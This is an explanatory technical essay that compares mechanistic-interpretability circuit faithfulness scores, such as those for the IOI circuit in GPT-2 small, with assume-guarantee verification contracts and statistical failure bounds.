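# Circuit faithfulness scores versus verification contracts for neural networks

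## Circuits, faithfulness scores and contracts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Much of this work involves finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out one particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it, running what remains on a dataset and measuring how much of the behaviour is left on average. The result is called the faithfulness score.

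Engineers in formal verification, who prove properties of software and hardware, use a different standard. They write a contract for a component, which guarantees that whenever the input meets a precondition, the output meets a stated condition. A single exception breaks the contract, however good the average result. Researchers have not settled how far a faithfulness score can support a contract, and the question matters most when someone wants to rely on a circuit in a system whose failures are serious.

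### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, the logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. The main components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how these parts fit together. Each component reads a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a plain sum:

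h_ℓ(x) = h_0(x) + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0(x) is the numerical encoding of the input x, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k.

Because each output stays in the stream as a separate term, it can influence every later component. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore represents the network as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. An experimenter can alter one edge and leave the others intact by subtracting the sender's contribution from a single receiver's input and adding a different value. A circuit is a subgraph containing some of the nodes and some of the edges.

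The task a circuit performs is defined less exactly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that researchers do not specify a task formally, but use a dataset of inputs and correct outputs instead. The best-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the network receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, to a circuit of 26 heads. Their inputs come from fifteen sentence templates with varying names, places and objects. Such a dataset, or the rule that generates it, is called the task distribution.

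### Three ways to remove a component

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing those components' outputs with values that carry no information about the detail being tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the usual methods. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation, also called patching, uses the component's output on another input, usually one with the same structure but the decisive detail changed. For IOI, that other input is a sentence with three different names, which has no right answer because no name is repeated.

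The choice of ablation can change which edges a circuit must include. Zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never produce in normal operation, and it can make the rest of the network behave oddly. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their usual range and remove only information that varies across the task distribution. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know in advance because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of previous characters that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation therefore leaves the edge's value unchanged, so the circuit can omit it. The circuit must include the edge under zero ablation, which removes the position information.

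Neither of the two circuits is wrong, because a circuit and its score have a definite meaning only for a specified ablation. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 26-head IOI circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

### A perfect score without a single match

The usual normalised score compares three versions of the network:

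faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The logit difference, m, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one ("Mary" minus "John"). *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) defines all three values of m as averages over the dataset, so a score of 1 means only that the circuit has the same average logit difference as the network. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one. Rai and colleagues note that the score can rise above 1, when the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the network does, or fall below 0, when the circuit does worse than the empty one. They also report that methods for finding circuits generally aim for a score of 0.8 or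 more.

Suppose the network's logit difference is 3.0 on every prompt and the empty circuit's is 0. The circuit gives 4.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Its average is 3.0, so its score is (3.0 − 0) / (3.0 − 0) = 1.0. On every prompt, though, the circuit misses the network's value by 1.5, which is half of that value, and these errors cancel in the average. Computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives the same score, since 4.5/3.0 and 1.5/3.0 also average to 1.0. Averaging the absolute differences between the circuit and the network prevents the cancellation, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes this as an option. On that measure, where 0 is perfect, the circuit scores 1.5.

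Something similar happens with real circuits. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) consider this variation largely benign in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. In their experiments, extremely poor scores tend to occur on prompts where the network itself shows little of the behaviour. Because the score divides by the amount of behaviour the network shows, a modest gap on these prompts becomes an enormous ratio.

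Their objection accounts for the most extreme outliers, but it doesn't apply to comparisons that involve no division. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the circuit and the network gave the higher logit to the same name. Under mean ablation, where the 26-head circuit scores 0.956, the two agreed on 99.5% of the prompts that the network answers correctly but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Some of that gap could come from prompts where the two logits are nearly equal, since a small disturbance can flip the answer, so the team also compared correct and incorrect prompts with similar margins. The gap persisted in every IOI setting they tried, although it shrank or disappeared on some other tasks. On IOI, at least, the circuit's answers match the correct answers more closely than they match the network's.

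### Contracts and how they chain

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) write a contract as ⟨α⟩ C ⟨γ⟩, which means that the component C guarantees γ under the assumption α. "Assumption" here means the same as "precondition", and the full name, assume-guarantee contract, comes from the assumption and the guarantee. In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) define contracts using sets. A component satisfies a contract if all of its behaviours that fall within the assumption also fall within the guarantee.

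A contract requires nothing of a component when the precondition fails, so a contract whose precondition no input can meet is true but useless. Li and colleagues use a separate check to rule this out. One contract "refines" another, meaning it is at least as strong, if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Anyone who has trouble proving a contract can therefore nearly always prove a weaker one by narrowing the precondition, but the weaker contract is useful in fewer situations.

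Contracts are attractive because they can be chained. If component 1 guarantees Q1 whenever P1 holds, component 2 guarantees Q2 whenever P2 holds, and Q1 implies P2, then the two in sequence guarantee Q2 whenever P1 holds. Suppose the first component turns any input between 0 and 1 into an output between 0 and 2, and the second gives a positive output for any input between −1 and 3. Everything from 0 to 2 lies between −1 and 3, so we can conclude, without examining the pair as a whole, that it gives a positive output for any input between 0 and 1. If the second contract required an input below 1.5, the two contracts would not chain, even if the first component's output never exceeded 1.2. A statement that the first component's output is 1 *on average* would not chain with the second contract, because it does not limit any individual output. Guarantees that hold with a certain probability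 can sometimes be chained, but the combined guarantee is usually weaker.

The rule comes from program verification. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare built on work by Robert Floyd. He wrote P{Q}R for "if P is true before program Q runs, R is true when it finishes", and gave a rule for composing programs that run one after another. *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces the assume-guarantee form, in which each component relies on good behaviour from the rest of the system, to a 1985 paper by Amir Pnueli. Hoare also wrote that programmers, instead of proving their programs correct, tried a reasonably wide variety of cases and, if the program worked on those, believed that it always would.

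*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) sketches such a chain for a system that contains a neural network, using the example of a car approaching a traffic light. The contract for the image classifier covers certain regions of input, each consisting of all images within a given distance of a known image, and guarantees that every image in a region gets the same label as the known one. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle guarantees that the car stops within three seconds of the label "red". Together, the contracts guarantee that the car stops for a red light if the camera image lies in one of the proven regions. For images outside these regions, the paper proposes a monitor that triggers a fail-safe action.

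*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interface between two of them does not preserve the meaning of the information that passes through it. In the car, that information is a label that anyone can read. Between two components of a transformer, it is a vector of activations in the residual stream, and contracts can't be chained until someone finds a precondition that can be stated in terms of such vectors.

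### Four claims about the same circuit

A contract for a circuit needs a guarantee, and the natural one is that the circuit agrees with the network. Let d(x) be the absolute difference between the circuit's and the network's logit differences on input x, and let the tolerance τ be the largest d(x) that counts as agreement. Agreement is useful because it lets us apply what we know about the circuit to the network. If someone proves that the circuit favours the correct name by at least 2.0 on every input of some kind, and that d(x) never exceeds 0.5 on those inputs, then the network favours the correct name by at least 1.5 on them.

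In the literature "the circuit agrees with the network" can mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Exact statement | For the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Good mean score | Under the distribution D, the average logit differences of circuit and network differ by at most τ | Score close to 1 on prompts from the templates |
| Probabilistic contract | For x drawn from D, d(x) exceeds τ with probability at most ε | Agreement on at least 99% of prompts from the templates |
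| Worst-case contract on a listed set or region | d(x) ≤ τ for every x in the set S | Agreement on every prompt that the templates can generate |
| Worst-case contract with a general precondition | d(x) ≤ τ for every x that meets the condition P | Agreement on every sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other |

The failing set contains all inputs that violate the tolerance. A probabilistic contract limits the probability that an input falls in this set, and a worst-case contract requires the set to be empty.

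Each claim implies the weaker ones above it only under certain conditions. A general contract covers a listed set if every member of the set meets the precondition. A contract on a set S yields a probabilistic contract if D places at most ε of its probability outside S. This condition holds trivially when S is the set of prompts that the templates generate. It can fail completely when S is a small ball around one input, because the task distribution may almost never produce an input in the ball. In that case, even a correct proof has no bearing on the mean score.

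A probabilistic contract guarantees a good mean only if the size of the failures is also bounded. Suppose τ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, with the network's average at 3.0 and the empty circuit's at 0, as before. If the error on a failing input is at most 3, the circuit's and network's averages differ by at most 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 3, or about 0.33, and the score lies between 0.89 and 1.11. If the error can be as large as 300, the averages can differ by about 3.3, and the score can be anywhere from about −0.1 to 2.1.

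A worst-case contract is stronger than a mean score only if the two use the same tolerance. The circuit in the cancelling example never misses by more than 1.5, so it satisfies a worst-case contract with τ = 2.0, but that contract would also admit a circuit with a score of 0.33. The contract and the score must also use the same ablation, unless the contract covers a range of ablation values. The contract in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this by requiring the circuit to stay faithful when the components outside it are set to any values that a continuous region of inputs can produce.

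Rai and colleagues measured how much faithfulness depends on the prompt distribution. They built variants of four tasks that changed the syntax, complexity or subject of the prompts but not the task itself, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Both circuits remained faithful on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. One circuit for recalling which object is in which box scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list and 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

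A good mean faithfulness score does not imply that a contract holds. The cancelling example has a perfect mean score, but its circuit fails on every prompt for any tolerance below 1.5. A probabilistic contract can also hold while the circuit fails on exactly the inputs that matter. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit on 26,000 IOI prompts, of which the network got 225 wrong. The circuit reproduced 14.2% of those errors and missed about 193, or 0.74% of all the prompts. A contract that allows failures on 1% of prompts could therefore hold despite all of these misses.

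A circuit can also match the network much less well on the worst inputs than on most. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the output probabilities of the IOI circuit and the network using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They tested a million pairs, each made up of an input and a second input used for the ablation. The divergence averaged 5.15 and was below 9.25 for 99% of the pairs, but it reached 14.64 for the worst. Many of the worst pairs involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace.

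Their dataset also shows why agreement on a listed set of prompts does not establish agreement on every input that meets a general precondition. In its prompts, one person gives another one of only eight possible objects. Checking every prompt would settle the question for those eight, but the authors suspect that the circuit could do very badly on a ninth. A sentence with a ninth object would still meet the general precondition in the last row of the table.

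### The question and five answers

A faithfulness score measures an average, so it is unclear whether the evidence behind it can support a worst-case contract, or at least a probabilistic one, and how much of that evidence still holds when an adversary picks the inputs. One approach is to keep testing circuits on typical inputs, with better scores, on the view that a circuit is meant to explain what a network ordinarily does. Another is to draw fresh inputs at random and use the observed failures to derive a probabilistic contract that holds with a stated confidence. Researchers from formal verification prefer to give the circuit and network to a verifier, a program that proves a property for all inputs in a region, returns a counterexample or stops without an answer. Others would change the network, through training or by substituting simpler parts, until it is easy enough to prove properties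 of its circuit. A final approach is to drop the worst case and prove something about the average, or make a reasoned estimate where a proof would take too much computation.

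## The case for testing circuits on typical inputs

Researchers usually test a circuit on the same kind of inputs they used to find it. A good argument for this is that a circuit explains a particular behaviour, and the dataset defines that behaviour. For example, the claim that 26 attention heads carry out IOI covers only sentences that mention two people, repeat one of the names and stop just before the other one is due. It doesn't cover sentences that repeat both names, or Python code, so it can still be true if the circuit and the network disagree on those inputs.

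The usual measurement also needs a task, because the logit difference has no meaning on a text without a right and a wrong answer. A circuit that agreed with the network on all text would probably have to include nearly every component, and so would explain nothing. Miller and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and expect every interpretation to miss some of the network's behaviour. Averaging a score over typical inputs also requires only ordinary runs of the network, so researchers can do it for models with billions of parameters.

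### The IOI circuit and its three criteria

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the IOI circuit this way in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). On 100,000 sentences from their templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They propose that the network lists the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

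Different groups of heads perform these steps. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and write its position into the residual stream, which signals that the name is a repeat. Induction heads produce a similar signal by a longer route. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up the signal and pass it to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and therefore mostly to "Mary". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to into the output.

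The circuit also includes negative name movers, which push the output away from the name they attend to, perhaps making the network's errors less severe. Backup name movers copy names only when the regular name movers are disabled. Disabling all the regular ones at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

Faithfulness is one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues set for the circuit. It requires the circuit's average logit difference, F(C), to be close to the network's, F(M). The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of the network's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the network's performance.

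The completeness criterion detects duplicate sub-circuits that a researcher has missed. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. Removing that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the network reveals the omission, because the circuit is now empty and fails, while the network still succeeds using the other copy. Completeness therefore requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the network without K.

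A circuit of this size has far too many subsets to check them all. The team first tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit passed, with only small gaps. It failed only when they built K greedily, adding one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference.

Minimality requires that, for each component, there is some set K of other components such that removing the component along with K gives a noticeably different result from removing K alone. Every component passed, but some contributed little more than 1% of the original logit difference.

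The faithfulness criterion alone did not justify the full circuit. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Tests on random subsets showed that this smaller circuit was incomplete, although the greedy search found about equally large failures in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that make the network fail. Since the network relies on spotting the repeated name, they repeated both names. In a story where John and Mary go to a shop and John then hands over some milk, they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the handover. The network ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. This supports the typical-input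 view, because a circuit found on ordinary sentences helped to predict where the network would fail on unusual ones. The evidence is modest, since the researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also did not analyze how the circuit itself behaves on these prompts, where the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern that never occurs in the original sentences.

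### Scoring on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this practice into a public competition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit section covers IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. The team holds that circuit analysis generally makes sense only where the model can do the task. GPT-2 small answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but hardly any of the arithmetic ones.

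Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual input, which supplies the values for resample ablation. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual because they think it largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. They say the metric largely defines the task too.

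The benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. A method typically ranks the edges of the network by importance, and the team takes the top of the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They compute the normalised faithfulness score f for each size and combine the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The faithfulness curve plots the faithfulness of C_k, the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, against k. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The two measures can disagree when a circuit does better than the full network. For example, an IOI circuit without the negative name movers may favour the correct name more strongly than the network does and score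 1.2, which raises the CPR but worsens the CMD. CPR suits a researcher looking for components that help with the task, while CMD suits one who wants the network's whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best methods reach a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder ARC questions in Llama, the best result is 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. The hidden test set for IOI uses names and objects absent from the public data, so a circuit that works only for the names and objects it was found on should score worse. This partly addresses the worry about a ninth object, although the score is still an average.

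The two metrics are now in regular use. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare ways of ranking edges and nodes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding strong negative components, since including them in the circuit lowers f and worsens the CMD. The penalty seems right for someone who wants the circuit to match the network, because a small circuit crowded with negative components does behave unlike the network.

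CMD has a limitation that matters more for contracts. It takes the absolute value of a whole circuit's score, not of each prompt's, so errors in opposite directions still cancel. The circuit whose errors of 1.5 cancelled out would add nothing to the CMD.

### Three hypothesis tests

A score of 0.87 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues propose statistical tests instead. Each starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the researcher holds to be true until the data make it implausible. In their three strictest tests the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the data give no good reason to reject it. (The caption of their results table has this the wrong way round, but the text and the appendix are clear.)

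They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two belong to compiled transformers, including the one that tracks the letter x, so their correct circuits are known. The other four come from trained networks: IOI, induction (continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text), docstring (naming the next variable in the documentation of a Python function) and greater-than (completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year).

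| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the network with a probability between 40% and 60% | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the network's score | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing most irrelevant edges would | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |

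The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the three tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit outscored the network on 24% of the prompts for IOI, 10% for docstring, 7% for greater-than and 3% for induction. The compiled circuits count as passing because they perform identically to their networks by design, so there is no difference for the test to measure.

The independence test assumes that if the circuit performs the whole task, the rest of the network's scores should not depend on how hard a prompt is for the full network. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores and compared it with the dependence that remained after they shuffled one set at random. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the scores were independent, was 0.01 for IOI, below their threshold of 0.05, and 0.669 for induction.

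The minimality test measures how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the score. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change, repeating this between 1,000 and 10,000 times per circuit. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the data rule out that removing it changes the score more than 90% of these random removals do. Researchers could drop about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or about 20% of IOI's, with little loss of faithfulness. The docstring circuit's minimality is doubtful. The paper's main text lists the circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

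These tests use only random draws from the task distribution, so people who favor testing on typical inputs have no reason to reject them. The results support a moderate version of that view. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues found the published IOI and greater-than circuits significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. The published circuits are real findings, but most are not the exact mechanisms that ideal circuits would be.

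Passing, however, is weak evidence that a circuit agrees with the network. With too few prompts, a test may miss a real difference, and the team did not study how often that happens. Equivalence also depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference. The circuit that misses by 1.5 in alternating directions scores higher than the network on exactly half the prompts, so it would pass, while a circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the network on every prompt would fail.

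### Does the score depend on the ablation?

Miller and colleagues gave the typical-input view its best-known difficulty. They list six choices that a researcher makes before measuring faithfulness.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads and MLP layers, the separate inputs of each head, single neurons, or sparse features |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
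| Value | Zero, an average, random noise, or the activation from another input |
| Token positions | Every position in the text, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Destroy information in a run on a normal input, or restore it in a run on an altered one |
| Set | Ablate the circuit, or ablate everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. They then varied those choices for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced nodes with their average values at specific positions and got a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially, and the median prompt scored well above 100%. This is awkward because the IOI circuit is a claim about edges, so ablating edges at the specified positions is the closest match to the original hypothesis. Resample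 ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations produced scores below 0%.

Smaller details also affected the scores, which were higher when the sentence named the subject first and rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging them gave a much higher score than calculating one percentage from the averages across prompts, as Wang and colleagues had done.

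Other circuits behaved similarly. For the docstring circuit, mean ablation of edges gave a far better result than resample ablation of the same edges. Another circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With the entire network mean-ablated, about a third of the answers are right, the same as guessing. With resample ablation none are right, because the replacement activations come from an athlete in a different sport and carry a wrong answer. The circuit's accuracy also fell to 0% under resample ablation. The circuit was meant only to show where the network recalls the fact, so this does not refute the original finding, but it shows that replacement activations can add wrong information as well as delete the original.

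Different ablations test different claims, a reply that Miller and colleagues largely make themselves. Zero ablation is appropriate if the IOI circuit is meant to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. A researcher who takes that prediction for granted, and wants only the mechanism that picks the right name, should use mean ablation. In Miller and colleagues' compiled transformers, three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly when it was defined by the same ablation the methods used. Stating the ablation as part of the claim therefore answers much of the objection, and the benchmark's fixed counterfactuals serve that purpose.

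This reply does not address the spread between prompts, which remains large when the ablation is fixed. Miller and colleagues think a good circuit should have low variance across the task distribution and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### Does the score depend on the dataset?

If the dataset defines the behaviour, a badly chosen dataset defines a strange one. Rai and colleagues tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the network reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They searched for a circuit on each task alone and on an even mixture of the two, keeping 5% of the network's edges each time. In Llama-3.1 8B, the faithfulness scores were as follows.

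| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's task, so the network evidently handles the tasks differently. The mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. It is mostly two mechanisms in one circuit, but a researcher who didn't know that the data were mixed couldn't tell this from its scores.

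The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues took the 136 pairs of prompt variants they compared from 32 variants and three models. For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than random noise could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The results varied a lot by task. All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs did. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the first and eighth objects in the list, between which faithfulness had dropped sharply, shared 41% of their combined edges. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76%.

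One-way transfer is ambiguous because the circuit that transfers may contain the other mechanism or only overlap with it. But a defender of typical inputs can grant all of this and say that the datasets were too broad. The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is consistent with this view. The usual procedure scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores over the dataset and picks the top edges. They instead group prompts with similar edge scores before averaging, then search for one circuit in each group. The resulting circuits had distinct patterns of faithfulness, although the researchers had not labeled the prompts by variant. They treat the groups as hypotheses about the network's mechanisms.

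Grouping makes the average more meaningful, but it does not supply the precondition a contract needs. Anyone can check a condition like "the sentence asks about the first object" by reading the sentence, but group membership depends on how the network's edges responded to the prompt. Finding out which circuit applies to a new sentence therefore requires running the network and computing the edge scores first.

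### Certifying the choice of components

Grouping leaves a second kind of dependence on the data. Two researchers may choose slightly different examples of the same behaviour and end up with different circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. It works with any method for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p, and run the method on what is left.
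2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their experiments) and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its true share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share of votes against it exceeds τ. In both cases, a statistical test must support the decision.
4. Abstain on every other component, which leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee is that a decision to include or exclude a component survives a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The number of edits, called the radius, is

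r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For image classifiers the team used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, and so r = 1.

Replacing one image makes no difference to the random subsets that omit it, and each subset omits it with probability 0.6. The replacement can therefore affect at most 40% of the subsets, so a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. With two replacements, a subset omits both images with probability 0.36, so the component could lose up to 64 percentage points and no longer have a majority. In general, if each subset omits an image with probability p and the component has more than a fraction τ of the votes, its majority is safe after r replacements as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the formula.

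At such a small radius, the exact wording of the theorem matters. In the March 2026 preprint, it covers datasets at an edit distance of *less than* r. With r = 1 that means zero edits, so the theorem would guarantee only that an unchanged dataset yields an unchanged decision. The ICML version covers a distance of *at most* r. The argument above supports this wording, so the guarantee does cover one edit.

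Anani and colleagues state that the circuit stays the same, but their proof shows only that the majority vote does not flip. A component needs more than 95% of the votes to enter the circuit, and after one edit the proof guarantees it only 55%. If a researcher reran the procedure on the edited dataset, the component could fall into the abstaining group and drop out of the circuit. The proof does rule out an included component becoming an excluded one, or the reverse.

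Deleting more prompts makes larger radii possible. For language tasks in GPT-2 small, the team used p = 0.95 or 0.99 and obtained radii between 8 and 59 on datasets of 100 prompts. At p = 0.99, a random subset contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsets contain none. It is easier to certify that a circuit hardly depends on any one prompt when the search uses so few, and the team acknowledges that heavy deletion can weaken the search when the dataset is small.

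The procedure seems to improve the circuits. In its conference abstract, *Certified Circuits* reports that certified circuits have up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components than uncertified ones, and that they hold up better on unusual data. Abstaining probably removes components that entered the circuit because of accidental features of a few examples.

The certificate covers which components the method selects, and does not limit how far the circuit's output may be from the network's on any input. Anani and colleagues draw this distinction when they contrast their work with proofs that a fixed circuit agrees with its network over a region of inputs. Their results show that certified circuits can often disagree with the network. In the March preprint, ResNet-101, an image classifier, recognised 81% of the test images from the standard ImageNet collection, and its certified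 circuits recognised 96%. The circuits and the network must therefore have given different answers on at least 15% of the images. On a set of photographs that other researchers had selected because classifiers get them wrong, the network recognised 9% and the circuits 94%, so they differed on at least 85%. Each circuit serves a single class and is tested only on images of that class, so leaving out the channels that favour other classes probably pushes it towards the right answer. That helps with recognising the object, but such a circuit is of little use for predicting what the network will do.

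## The case for turning test scores into statistical bounds

Ordinary test runs can supply what the certificate of Anani and colleagues leaves out, a limit on how often circuit and network disagree. Instead of averaging the errors, a researcher counts the prompts on which the error exceeds the tolerance and works out how common such prompts could be in the whole task distribution. The result is a probabilistic contract:

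*With confidence 1 − δ, circuit and network differ by more than τ on at most a fraction ε of the task distribution.*

A statistical bound needs only the runs that a faithfulness score already requires, and it also covers prompts that nobody tested. Even so, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that researchers seldom report uncertainty for the circuits they find. That uncertainty can be considerable. Rai and colleagues randomly resampled a circuit's 200 test prompts twice and compared the two faithfulness scores, repeating this 2,000 times for each circuit. On sequence completion, the 95th percentile of the gap between the two scores ranged from 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points, and on entity binding it was larger.

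### A test without failures

Suppose the circuit fails, meaning that d(x) exceeds τ, on a fraction p of the task distribution. Each independent draw then passes with probability 1 − p, and n draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were ε or more, this probability would be at most

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

A researcher who sees no failure can therefore rule out every failure rate that would have made such a clean test less likely than δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the zero-failure bound:

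ε = ln(1/δ) / n

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. If 3,000 prompts produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the circuit fails on at most 0.1% of the distribution. Drug safety specialists call this formula the rule of 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

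The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, not to any particular circuit. If the true failure rate is above 0.1%, a test of 3,000 prompts will find no failures at most one time in twenty, so the researcher will issue a false contract at most that often. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many prompts, while making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

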